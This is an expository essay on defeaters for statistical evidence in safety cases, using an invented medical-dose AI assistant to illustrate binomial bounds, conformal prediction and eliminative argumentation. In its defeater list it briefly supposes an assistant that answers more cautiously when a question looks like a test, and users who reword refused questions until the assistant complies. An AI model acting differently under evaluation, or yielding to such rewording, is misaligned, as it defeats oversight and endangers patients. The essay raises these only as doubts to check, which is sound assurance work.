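# Defeaters for Statistical Evidence in Safety Arguments

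## Safety arguments, calibrated bounds and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case, and regulators of critical systems often ask for one before they let a system into service. Some of the evidence may be statistical. A team tries the system on a sample of cases, counts the failures and computes an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated chance that the limit is wrong. That chance accounts only for bad luck in drawing the sample. If experts marked the cases wrongly, or if the sample differed greatly from real use, the limit may be worthless even if the arithmetic is correct. Writers on assurance call such a specific reason for doubt a defeater.

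Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare an assurance case to a legal case. A prosecutor presents evidence, such as fingerprints, and argues why the jury should take them as a sign of guilt. In an assurance case, an argument likewise connects evidence, such as test results, to a claim about the system.

In an invented example, an AI assistant answers questions about medicine doses. Experts mark 3,000 of its answers and find 15 of them dangerous. The company that wants to release the assistant has to support the claim that at most 1% of its answers in use are dangerous. The marked answers are the evidence, and the argument is the step from the 0.5% rate in the sample to the claim.

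That step is not a proof, because the claim could be false even if the evidence is exactly as described. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but new information can remove that support. Goodenough and his co-authors write the pattern as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions. The list is left open because nobody can identify every exception in advance, much as no hazard analysis finds every hazard. An assurance case therefore always remains open to revision.

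### Three kinds of defeater

A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. Suppose a hospital checks another 2,000 of the assistant's answers after launch and finds 40 dangerous ones. The observed rate is 2%, and the exact lower limit at 95% confidence is about 1.5%. If the hospital checked the answers properly, the claim that at most 1% are dangerous is false for that hospital's questions, whatever the earlier sample showed.

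An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence for a claim. Suppose one of the experts worked from an outdated dosing table. Then 15 is no longer a reliable count of the dangerous answers among the 3,000, and a limit computed from it is unsupported. The claim may still be true, but the company no longer has a reason to believe it.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the experts marked all 3,000 answers correctly, but every question came from a pharmacist, while the company intends to sell the assistant to patients. The count is right and the claim may still be true, but a rate for pharmacists' questions does not justify a claim about patients' questions. An undercutting defeater is easy to confuse with a rebutting one because both cast doubt on the same claim, but only a rebutting defeater makes the claim false.

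The label a doubt gets depends partly on how the author words the evidence. Goodenough's (2015) talk slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, give the example of tests that engineers are supposed to have drawn at random from an operational profile (a description of how often each kind of use occurs). Doubt about how they drew the tests is an undermining defeater in this example, because randomness was part of the evidence as stated. If the evidence is stated only as "15 dangerous answers among 3,000 marked", the same doubt undercuts the inference. The choice of label matters little as long as the doubt appears somewhere. The three labels are most useful as prompts for a reviewer to check the claim, then the evidence, then the step between them, since many people stop after checking the claim.

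### From Bacon to eliminative argumentation

The idea of supporting a claim by removing reasons to doubt it goes back to Francis Bacon, who in the early seventeenth century recommended induction by elimination over simply accumulating favourable instances. In the twentieth century, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this idea into a measure. If someone has identified n reasons to doubt a hypothesis and eliminated i of them, its "Baconian probability" is i out of n. This expression cannot be reduced like a fraction, because two out of four leaves two doubts, while one out of two leaves only one.

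The idea of defeaters comes from a separate line of work on argument. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin objected that formal logic misdescribes how people argue. They make a claim, support it with data, and rely on a usually unspoken rule, which he called the warrant, to get from the data to the claim. The warrant itself needs defending, and the claim may need a qualifier such as "presumably". John Pollock later sorted the ways such an argument can fail into rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining ones.

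In a 2012 report, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, used defeasible reasoning to identify doubts and Bacon's induction to explain why removing them should raise confidence. A year later, their *Eliminative Induction* applied the scheme to the keypad of a medical device. Logs with no user errors were the evidence that the key markings were unambiguous. They attached three undercutting defeaters to this inference: there may have been too few trials to cover every confusing situation, the users may have been untypical, and the conditions of use may have been untypical. In their example, the team had eliminated only the first, which is also the only one that a larger sample of the same kind would help with.

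The three published a full report on the method in 2015, by then calling it eliminative argumentation. Industry has made some use of it. BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-critical products, built six assurance cases by other means between 2010 and 2016, then used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. The company thought the result more honest because the method let its engineers doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, but this is its opinion of its own work rather than a measured comparison.

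In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe Assurance 2.0, a method in which the main argument stays positive and defeaters test it. They value defeaters chiefly as a guard against confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports one's view, and they compare a defeater of an argument to a hazard in a system. They treat eliminative argumentation, which refutes every reason the top claim could be false, as a contrary approach, though their software can also accommodate it. The disagreement matters less for a statistical bound than it may seem, because under either approach somebody has to find the doubts about the bound and deal with each one.

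### A limit from counting errors

A calibrated bound is a limit on an error rate, computed from held-out marked cases. The simplest one uses only the count of errors. In the dose example, the sample rate is 15 in 3,000, or 0.5%. The true rate could be higher, because a different 3,000 questions might have produced dangerous answers more often. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, shows how much higher it could plausibly be.

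The method works by supposing a true rate and asking how surprising the observed count would then be. If the true rate were 0.7%, one would expect 21 dangerous answers in 3,000, and a count of 15 or fewer would still turn up about 11% of the time. At a true rate of 0.8% the chance of seeing 15 or fewer drops to 3.4%, and at 1% it is only 0.19%. Somewhere between 0.7% and 0.8% the chance passes through 5%. The rate at which it does so is the upper limit at 95% confidence. In symbols, the limit is the value u for which

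P(Bin(3000, u) ≤ 15) = 0.05,

where Bin(3000, u) stands for the number of errors in 3,000 independent trials that each fail with probability u. Solving this gives u ≈ 0.77%.

*RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on automated graders, gives the usual shortcut for computing u. For x errors in n trials at 95% confidence, u is the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, here 16 and 2,985. A beta distribution is a standard family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. As the paper points out, the beta quantile is only a way to compute the binomial limit. It does not bring in a prior opinion about the error rate, as a beta distribution often does in Bayesian statistics.

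The company needs at most 1%, so a limit of 0.77% passes. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies how often such a check will succeed, states that certification succeeds when the upper limit is no greater than the target. The margin is the distance between the two, which in the example is 0.23 percentage points, or five more dangerous answers than the experts found. With 20 dangerous answers the limit would have been 0.97%, still a pass, and with 21 it would have been 1.01%, a failure. The calculation cannot show whether the experts overlooked six dangerous answers among the 2,985 they passed.

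*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same bound to harmful output from language models, as a baseline, and points out two weaknesses. When a tester sees no harmful output, the lower limit is zero, which is uninformative about a model that rarely does harm. Both limits also hold only at the chosen confidence level. A safety case depends on the upper limit, which has the corresponding problem that it never reaches zero. Even if the experts had found no dangerous answers in 3,000, the limit would still have been 0.10%.

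### Split conformal prediction

The binomial bound judges a finished system. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and others developed, instead adjusts the system's output until it meets a target. In place of a single answer the system returns a set of answers, and the method fixes how large the sets must be so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, 1 − α. For a target of 90%, α is 0.1. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose that the dose assistant can attach a probability to each dose on a list. The procedure is then:

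1. Set aside n = 1,000 questions whose right answer is known and which played no part in training the model.
2. Give each question a score that is high when the model does badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right dose.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 1,001 × 0.9 is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score.
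4. For each new question, return every dose whose score is at or below the threshold.

The sets contain the right dose with probability at least 90%, for any model and any distribution of questions. The proof ranks the new question's score among the 1,000 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 positions, so the chance that it falls no higher than the 901st smallest is at least 901 in 1,001, or just over 90%. The model's quality affects only the size of the sets. A poor model still satisfies the guarantee, but its lists of doses are too long to be useful.

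A safety case has to account for the fact that the guaranteed 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. The team has only one set, and once it has fixed those 1,000 questions and its threshold, the share of future questions covered can be below 90%. Vovk derived the distribution of this coverage, which for 1,000 questions and a 90% target is a beta distribution with parameters 901 and 100. Angelopoulos and Bates summarise it as typically between 88% and 92%. A little under half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and one in twenty gives less than about 88.4%.

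*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail determines how often a team gets a bad calibration set. The standard theorem therefore doesn't prove the claim that "our sets are right at least 90% of the time." The tail figure of 88.4% is safer to quote. It is also a binomial bound, since 99 errors in 1,000 trials give an upper limit of 11.6% on the error rate at 95% confidence, which corresponds to 88.4% coverage.

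Both methods also average across groups. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which the sets always contain the right answer for a group making up 90% of the population and never for the remaining 10%, yet coverage still meets the 90% target. The binomial limit has the same weakness. If 150 of the 3,000 dose questions concerned children and all 15 dangerous answers were among them, the rate of dangerous answers for children would be 10%, but the overall limit would still be 0.77%.

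### What the two methods assume

Conformal prediction needs exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable when every reordering has the same joint probability (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Informally, someone who saw the calibration cases and the new case in shuffled order could not tell which was new. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy the condition, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeable cases need not be independent, but any dependence between them must be symmetric.

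The binomial formula also requires independent trials with the same chance of failure. Suppose the 3,000 questions consisted of 300 questions, each asked in ten slightly different wordings. Dangerous answers would then tend to come in clumps of up to ten, so the 15 observed might come from only two questions, and a limit calculated from 3,000 independent trials would be too tight.

These formal conditions depend on simpler ones about how people collected and used the data. The table lists the simpler conditions as they apply to the dose assistant.

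| What has to be true | One way it could fail |
|---|---|
| Future questions come from the same source as the marked ones | The company tests on pharmacists' questions and sells to patients |
| The marks are right | Two experts disagree on what counts as dangerous, and only one of them marks |
| The team reports the result of a plan it made beforehand | It tries eight versions of the assistant and reports the best |
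| The assistant has not met the marked questions before | The questions, with their answers, were in its training data |
| Nobody chooses questions in order to make it fail | A user rewords a refused question until the assistant complies |
| The tested assistant is the one on sale | An update changes the model after the marking |

The first five rows correspond to distribution shift, label error, selection, leakage and adversarial inputs, which are the main kinds of defeater for statistical evidence. The last is an ordinary matter of version control, which Goodenough et al. include among the typical defeaters for any test result. You can't tell from a limit of 0.77% whether any of the six conditions holds.

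### Two senses of confidence

The 95% confidence attached to the limit of 0.77% describes the procedure that produced the limit. If many teams each drew a fresh sample and computed a limit this way, at least 95% of the limits would lie at or above the true rate, provided the assumptions held every time. It does not follow that the claim about this assistant is 95% likely to be true. *error statistics 2011* (2015), an essay on the philosophy of statistical inference, argues that error probabilities belong to the tests and estimators, not to the hypothesis. There is one assistant, and its rate either is below 1% or is not. We could speak of how often the hypothesis holds only if universes were "as plenty as blackberries", a phrase the essay borrows from Charles Peirce.

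A regulator nevertheless wants to know how strongly to believe the claim, and this strength of belief is the second sense of "confidence". Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein define confidence as belief in the truth of a claim and measure it by the doubts that have been removed. They contrast this measure with ordinary probability using a program made of four blocks of code. Suppose that each block has one chance in a thousand of containing a gross error, one that appears whenever the block runs. Before any test, the program is free of such errors with probability 0.996. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this to 0.999, a gain that seems too small to justify the test. By their measure, the same test raises the number of doubts removed from none out of four to three out of four.

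The counting has its own faults, some of which its inventors acknowledge. If they argue over the program's two possible paths instead of its four blocks, the same test yields one out of two, so the counts cannot be used to rank arguments. A count also doesn't measure the margin by which a doubt was eliminated. Once 15,000 successful tests have eliminated a doubt about the failure rate, 15,000 more add nothing to the count. For the dose assistant, "the upper limit may exceed 1%" counts as an eliminated doubt whether the experts found 15 dangerous answers or none, although most people would rather release the assistant that gave none.

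Their most useful suggestion here is to put any probability into the claim itself, as in "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then argue separately about the reasons to doubt that claim. Goodenough's talk does the same with a system that counts as reliable if its chance of failure on demand is below 0.001 at 99% statistical certainty. The separate argument about doubts is called a confidence argument, a term from Richard Hawkins and colleagues, who in 2011 proposed keeping the reasons to believe a safety case apart from the safety case itself. For the assistant, the claim to be doubted is then "at most 1% of answers are dangerous, with 95% confidence". The remaining 5% is the only doubt that the statistics already quantify.

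Bloomfield and his co-authors allow three ways to treat every other doubt: show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or, if it is small enough, accept it openly as a residual risk. Evidence can resolve many doubts. For example, a second panel of experts can re-mark a sample of the answers to find out how often the first panel erred. But some doubts will remain when the decision is made, since no data from before launch can establish what patients will ask a year later. Anyone who writes or reviews such a case therefore has to work out which doubts evidence can remove and which the case must declare.

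## Setting out the argument so that every assumption can be doubted

The safety case for the dose assistant starts from a count of marked answers and has to end with a statement about patients. Bloomfield and colleagues call the starting point a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, and the end point a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the system. In their example, the measured claim is that a program's tests meet a demanding standard of code coverage, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. For the assistant, the measured claim is "15 of 3,000 marked answers were dangerous", and the useful claim is "at most 1% of answers in use will be dangerous".

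Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that the properties engineers can observe directly are usually far removed from the ones they need to assure. They regard connecting the two, one intermediate claim at a time, as a central task of an assurance case. For the assistant the chain runs as follows:

1. The experts marked 15 of 3,000 answers as dangerous.
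2. 15 of the 3,000 answers were dangerous. This follows if the experts marked correctly.
3. On further questions drawn the same way, at most 0.77% of the assistant's answers would be dangerous, with 95% confidence. This follows if the questions were independent draws, the company fixed its plan before it saw the marks, and the assistant had not met the questions before.
4. At most 1% of answers in use will be dangerous. This follows if patients' questions come from the same source as the sample, nobody words questions to provoke a dangerous answer, and the company sells the version it tested.

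Even the measured claim, on line 2, goes a little beyond the record, which contains only the experts' marks. The binomial calculation supports only the step from line 2 to line 3. The whole chain rests on seven premises, and each should have its own node, or box in the diagram of the argument, so that a defeater can target that premise alone. If the company writes a single box labelled "the sample is representative", a reviewer who discovers that the assistant saw the questions in training can object only to the whole box, and later readers won't know whether the objection calls for new questions or new experts.

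The proof behind the calculation can stay outside the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a self-contained body of reasoning a theory, and they advise citing it without reproducing it because assurance arguments are already hard to read. However, they require any constraint on which the theory depends to appear in the argument as a side-claim, which is a statement, placed beside a step, that must be true for the step to work. Each side-claim must have its own evidence, and some of that evidence will concern the sample rather than the assistant. For instance, a log of how the company collected its questions supports the premise that the draws were independent, although it contains nothing about doses.

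### An eliminative argument

Goodenough and colleagues draw what they call a confidence map, made of claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless", and undermining ones begin with "But". Part of the map for the assistant would read:

- **Claim:** At most 1% of answers in use will be dangerous.
- **Rebutting:** Unless more than 1% of answers are dangerous on questions like those in the sample.
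- **Evidence:** 15 dangerous answers in 3,000, which gives an upper limit of 0.77%.
- **Undermining:** But the experts passed some dangerous answers.
- **Inference rule:** If the upper limit from the marked answers is at most 1%, then at most 1% of answers in use will be dangerous.
- **Undercutting:** Unless patients ask different questions from those in the sample.
- **Undercutting:** Unless some of the questions were rewordings of others.

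The evidence sits under a defeater, not directly under the claim. Goodenough and his co-authors hold that a successful test does not support a claim until someone can say which doubt it eliminates. The inference rule should have its own node because most safety cases leave it unwritten. Once written down, this rule is plainly weak because it treats a limit that holds for the sample as one that holds in use.

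Anyone can go on raising doubts for ever, so the map needs stopping points. The map's author ends a branch with a shaded circle when no further doubt seems credible. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) uses a more recent version of the notation, which ends a branch with "OK" when the evidence resolves the doubt and "residual" when the author accepts it. This version also has a label for evidence that does not exist yet, so the company could enter a planned re-marking of the answers.

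Goodenough uses this layout to argue for his reliability target, a failure probability below 0.001 at 99% certainty. One rebutting defeater is that the code contains errors that an analysis tool could find without running it. The evidence against this defeater is a report from such a tool that shows no errors. Four undermining defeaters attack the report:

- The tool may miss some kinds of error.
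- Somebody may have used it incorrectly.
- A human reviewer may have overlooked a real error among the possible ones.
- The team may not have analysed all the code.

Even a perfect report would leave an undercutting defeater, because this kind of analysis cannot detect timing errors or mistaken requirements, and these may cause failures too often.

The report therefore comes nowhere near establishing 0.001 at 99%, but enough failure-free tests could. If the true failure probability were 0.001, each test would succeed with probability 0.999, and n independent tests would all succeed with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 99% certainty, that chance of a lucky run must be at most 1%:

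0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9.

The engineers need 4,603 tests without a failure. Such a run would be even less likely if the true failure probability were higher, so the calculation also covers those cases. It uses the exact binomial bound from the dose example, with a count of zero. A plan that allowed one failure would need 6,636 tests.

The evidence from these 4,603 tests has its own defeaters. Suppose a defect appears only after the system has run for a week, and the engineers restart the system before every test. All the tests will pass, but they will provide no evidence about that defect. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object more basically to the claim that software fails at random, as hardware does. They complain that academic papers have left this claim unchallenged although many practising engineers distrust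 it. The usual answer is that the randomness lies in the demands that reach the software. This can be right, but it assumes that the tests are random draws from the demands of real use, and that assumption needs its own node in the argument.

### A separate confidence argument

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, puts the confidence argument outside the main diagram. Small black squares on the diagram, called assurance claim points, mark the parts that have a confidence argument explaining why the reader should trust them. For the assistant, the safety argument would then contain only the useful claim, the limit of 0.77% below it, and the marked answers below that.

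According to the summary by Goodenough and colleagues, an author can put an assurance claim point on the evidence, the context (the explanatory notes beside a claim) or the inference. A point on the evidence would lead to the reasons for trusting the experts' marks, one on the context to the reasons for accepting the company's definition of a dangerous answer, and one on the inference to the reasons for thinking that the sample resembles real use. Those reasons form a confidence argument, which has to support three claims: that part of the safety argument has credible support, the author has identified the gaps in this support, called assurance deficits, and the remaining gaps are acceptable.

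Hawkins and colleagues split the argument in this way because mixing the two usually produces a larger, "often rambling" argument whose main structure is hard to see. In a typical use described in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, the safety argument covers the mitigation of all hazards, and the confidence argument gives reasons to believe that the list of hazards is complete. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration and other authorities recommend a separate confidence argument.

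The risk is that a busy reader approves the short diagram and never opens the confidence arguments. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that in a very large case, developers may have to write confidence arguments only for the points with the highest risk. For a statistical bound, the point on the inference has to come first, because most of the seven premises fall there. Goodenough and his co-authors adopted the split in 2012 but changed the confidence argument to name each defeater and the evidence that eliminates it, so a reviewer can check the individual doubts and not just a general assurance that the developers have found them.

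### Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, the numbered chain would be the main argument for the assistant, and the premises would be side-claims. A defeater may point at any node, including another defeater. Most defeaters are exploratory, meaning they give some reason to doubt the node without necessarily contradicting it. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to.

Each claim and each defeater has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues set out how the values spread from the bottom of the argument to the top:

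| Part of the argument | Rule |
|---|---|
| Evidence | If it is present, the measured claim above it is true |
| Assumption that the author has labelled and justified | True |
| Claim with nothing below it | Unsupported |
| Ordinary step | The claim above is true if all subclaims and side-claims are true, and otherwise unsupported |
| Exploratory defeater | If it is false, it has no effect. If it is true or unsupported, the claim it challenges becomes unsupported |
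| Exact defeater | The claim it challenges takes the opposite value, or is unsupported if the defeater is |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | Counts as false |

The step from a measured claim to a useful one also depends on how well the evidence separates the useful claim from its opposite. One measure of this, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is log[P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], where E is the evidence and C the useful claim. The useful claim counts as true if the value is strongly positive, unsupported if it is near zero, and false if it is strongly negative. People can also apply the idea without numbers. An exact figure for the dose claim would require a judgement about how likely different rates are, since "at most 1%" covers many of them, but comparing two single rates shows the principle. A count of 15 in 3,000 is about 104 times as probable at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, and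 rates above 1% make it less probable still. The evidence therefore strongly favours the claim, as long as the seven premises hold.

### Why a sustained defeater does not make the claim false

Suppose a reviewer attaches the defeater "every question in the sample came from a pharmacist" to the side-claim that patients' questions come from the same source as the sample, and the company's records confirm the defeater. In the language of Assurance 2.0, the defeater is sustained. The side-claim is then unsupported, whatever evidence it had before. It could still be true, because the defeater is not its negation, and patients might turn out to ask much the same things as pharmacists.

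The useful claim then becomes unsupported as well, because the step to it needs every subclaim and side-claim to be true, and one of them no longer is.

Suppose the company also had firm evidence that patients ask different questions, so that the side-claim was false. The useful claim would still only be unsupported. The step has the form "if these premises hold, the rate is at most 1%", so a false premise doesn't show that the rate is above 1%. Inferring that it does is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent. If patients ask easier questions than pharmacists, for example, the true rate might be 0.2%.

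To show that the useful claim is false, a reviewer needs evidence against the claim itself. The hospital that found 40 dangerous answers in 2,000 has such evidence. That count is about 2,500 times as probable at a true rate of 2% as at 1%, and it is even less probable at any rate below 1%. Good's measure is therefore strongly negative, so the claim is false for that hospital.

A claim may also be unsupported because nobody has yet investigated a doubt about it. Under these rules, even a doubt with no argument behind it makes a claim unsupported. The reviewer can tell which situation applies by looking at the defeater. If the defeater is true, the company has to change the case, perhaps by drawing a new sample from patients or by selling only to pharmacists. If the defeater is itself unsupported, the next step is to find out whether it is true. Either way, the company cannot yet rely on the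 claim. Bloomfield and his co-authors add that if the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", "unsupported" means the same as "false" to an outsider.

When they published these rules in 2024, their software could not yet handle false claims. Goal Structuring Notation, another way of drawing assurance cases, has no "unsupported" value. Its users mark a refuted claim with a large X and use expert judgement to decide how it affects the claims above.

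### Positive and negative arguments

Bloomfield and his co-authors prefer a positive argument because it gives constructive reasons for believing something good about the system. In a regulated field, they expect several layers of review to remove undue optimism. Their logic also reveals a mistake that authors can make when arguing negatively. Showing that the experts marked badly does not show that the rate exceeds 1%, so an author who lists "the marks are wrong" as a way for the claim to be false commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Goodenough's layout avoids this if the author classes wrong marks as an undermining defeater.

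Diemert and colleagues reply that an argument that sets out to prove a system safe invites confirmation bias, and they cite the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan. Investigators found that the organisations responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Diemert and colleagues concede that listing doubts does not fully solve the problem, because it replaces the question of whether the claims support the conclusion with whether the list of doubts is complete, which needs its own argument.

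The disagreement is partly about where to start, because an author using Assurance 2.0 can also argue eliminatively, by attaching an exact defeater to the positive claim and then refuting it. There is a case for using both styles for a statistical bound. The conditions of the binomial theorem are few and exactly stated, so a positive argument can cover all of them as side-claims. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways real use may differ from a test, so looking for doubts is more useful there. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) now expects better practice to come mainly from improving how safety cases are built, including a deliberate search for ways the system may be unsafe, and less from new notations.

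### Premises in a footnote

All three layouts fail if the diagram omits the premises. Suppose the company writes a single step, "by the Clopper–Pearson bound, at most 1% of answers will be dangerous", and states only in a footnote that this assumes independent and identically distributed questions. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the measured claim counts as true because the marking record is present. The software also treats each step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. The step has no side-claims that could lack support, so the useful claim counts as true too.

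The footnote may hide a decisive fault, such as a sample of only 300 questions, each asked in ten wordings. If all 15 dangerous answers came from two of those questions, counting questions instead of wordings gives 2 failures in 300. The exact upper limit on the share of questions that can draw a dangerous answer is then about 2.1%. That limit also applies to the rate of dangerous answers, and it is more than twice what the safety case allows. Whether the same records pass or fail therefore depends on a condition outside the diagram.

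The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies eliminative argumentation to mathematical proofs and finds the same three places for doubt: the claim, the evidence and the inference. A proof of the binomial bound is beyond reasonable doubt as mathematics, but it doesn't show how the company collected its questions.

Moving the footnote into an assumption node is an improvement, because a reviewer can then challenge it directly. But under the rules, a justified assumption counts as true without any evidence, so a premise that the company can check should be a side-claim with evidence below it. The company can compare the 3,000 questions and remove the rewordings. It cannot learn from its records whether patients will keep rewording a refused question until the assistant complies, so that premise has to be an assumption, with the reason for accepting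 it written beside it.

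## Searching for defeaters and choosing which to examine first

The dose claim rests on seven premises, but the argument does not include a list of the ways each could fail. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expect a company's own engineers to be poor at finding possible failures because the engineers want a particular answer. Without intending to deceive, an engineer who hopes to show that a system is safe may pick tests that it passes. A fixed procedure helps because it makes people ask questions they would otherwise skip.

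### A search in five passes

The easiest way to search for defeaters is to negate each premise. "The marks are right" becomes "the experts passed some dangerous answers", and "the questions were independent draws" becomes "some questions are rewordings of others". A bare negation such as "the draws were not independent" is too vague to investigate, so the searcher should make it more specific until someone could look it up or test it.

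The next step is to follow the data from collection to report and ask at each handover what went in, what came out, and who could already see the results. Suppose the company collected 3,100 questions but set aside 100 because its experts could not agree on the answers. The report would correctly describe 15 dangerous answers in 3,000. If seven of the missing 100 answers were dangerous, the full count would be 22 in 3,100 and the exact upper limit would be 1.01%, which fails. A searcher who compares the number of answers at each stage will notice the gap.

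The third pass uses standard questions about the type of evidence. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Yuan and Kelly took common patterns of reasoning from informal logic and attached questions that test how plausible an argument is. The dose case relies on two common patterns, expert opinion and inference from a sample. For expert opinion, the questions are whether the experts know this particular field and whether other experts agree with them. For the sample, the questions are who chose it and what they left out.

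Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist for AI safety cases in the same spirit. One entry is equivocation, where a key term changes meaning between parts of the case. For example, the marking guide for the dose assistant might call an answer dangerous only if it could cause lasting injury, while a regulator takes "dangerous" to cover any harm. Other entries, such as whether the team has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable, are less useful because any team can tick them.

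Then somebody should write a counter-case, an argument that more than 1% of answers in use are dangerous. Barrett and colleagues recommend a lighter version called a pre-mortem, in which the team supposes that the safety case has failed and asks for the most likely reason. A counter-case with numbers can also reveal doubts that matter only in combination. Suppose the experts missed six dangerous answers, so that the ordinary rate is 0.7%. Suppose also that 4% of real questions come from users who reword a refused question until the assistant complies, and that one in ten of the resulting answers is dangerous. The overall rate is then

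0.96 × 0.7% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.07%.

With the missed answers alone the rate would be 0.7%, and with the persistent users alone it would be 0.88%.

The last step is to bring in outsiders. Barrett and colleagues propose that the team searches first and repairs what it can, followed by colleagues who did not build the case, and then third parties such as independent researchers or government agencies. They compare this to a trial, in which the opposite biases of defence and prosecution largely correct each other. In one example they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch inadvertently, and a participant credited the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. The comparison is weaker if the outsiders depend on the company for future work, because they may then be biased in the same direction as the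 team.

Outsiders may also know things about how the assistant is used that the company does not. A nurse could point out that patients' questions change whenever a new medicine reaches the market. A hospital that piloted the assistant may have its own count of dangerous answers. A security tester might ask whether the assistant answers more cautiously when a question looks like part of a test, and none of the seven premises rules this out.

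### The list for the dose assistant

The five passes give the list below. The defeater types apply if the safety case states its evidence as "15 of 3,000 marked answers were dangerous". Line numbers refer to the four-line chain from the experts' marks to the claim about use.

| | Defeater | Type | Where it attaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | The experts passed some dangerous answers | Undermining | Line 2: the marks are right |
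| D2 | The marking guide defines "dangerous" more narrowly than the claim does | Undermining | Line 2: the marks are right |
| D3 | Some questions are rewordings of others | Undercutting | Line 3: independent draws |
| D4 | The company set aside answers on which the experts disagreed | Undercutting | Line 3: plan fixed beforehand |
| D5 | The company tried several versions and reported the best | Undercutting | Line 3: plan fixed beforehand |
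| D6 | The questions and their answers were in the training data | Undercutting | Line 3: questions new to the assistant |
| D7 | Developers tuned the assistant on earlier marks for the same questions | Undercutting | Line 3: questions new to the assistant |
| D8 | The questions came from pharmacists, not patients | Undercutting | Line 4: same source as real use |
| D9 | Patients' questions change after launch | Undercutting | Line 4: same source as real use |
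| D10 | Users reword refused questions until the assistant complies | Undercutting | Line 4: nobody provokes dangerous answers |
| D11 | The assistant answers more cautiously when a question looks like a test | Undercutting | The step from line 3 to line 4 |
| D12 | The company changed the model after the marking | Undercutting | Line 4: tested version is the one on sale |
| D13 | A pilot hospital's records show that more than 1% of answers are dangerous | Rebutting | Line 4: the claim itself |

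Ten of the thirteen defeaters are undercutting, so a reviewer who checked only the count and the claim would miss most of the list. D11 has no premise to attack, so the company should add the premise that the assistant behaves in use as it did under test, and find evidence for it.

### Asking engineers for exceptions

BlackBerry QNX, the operating-system maker, reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) that eliminative induction in 2018 found more than twenty problems that earlier assurance cases had missed. Some needed changes that would take time, and for these the company sent its certification body thirteen requests, each admitting a departure from the standard and setting out a plan to correct it.

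Much of the gain came from rewording questions. The company requires programmers to publish the results of an automatic code check when they submit a change for review. Programmers had always said yes when asked whether they followed this rule, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. When asked whether they could think of a time they had not followed it, some said that people did not always publish new results after revising a change. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

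Another of the problems closely resembles D8. QNX injects errors into the core of its operating system to test how the system handles them, and its engineers could not rule out that the injected errors differed from the random errors that occur in the field. The company has since tried to make the tests more realistic.

Hobbs concedes that audits could have found all his examples without the new method, although they had not. A team working on its seventh assurance case for the same product might also have found more problems without it. The engineers eliminated most of the doubts they raised, but the account doesn't give the total, so the share that led to a real problem is unknown. Still, the rewording takes almost no effort. The dose company could ask its experts which answers they hesitated over longest before passing them.

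### Language models as searchers

Several groups have asked language models to generate defeaters. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) reviewed fourteen publications, six of which proposed this. Only eight of the fourteen described any test of their method. Those tests checked the model's knowledge of a notation, compared its output with something people had already written, or compared models and prompts with each other. A model could do well on all of these tests and still miss the most important defeater.

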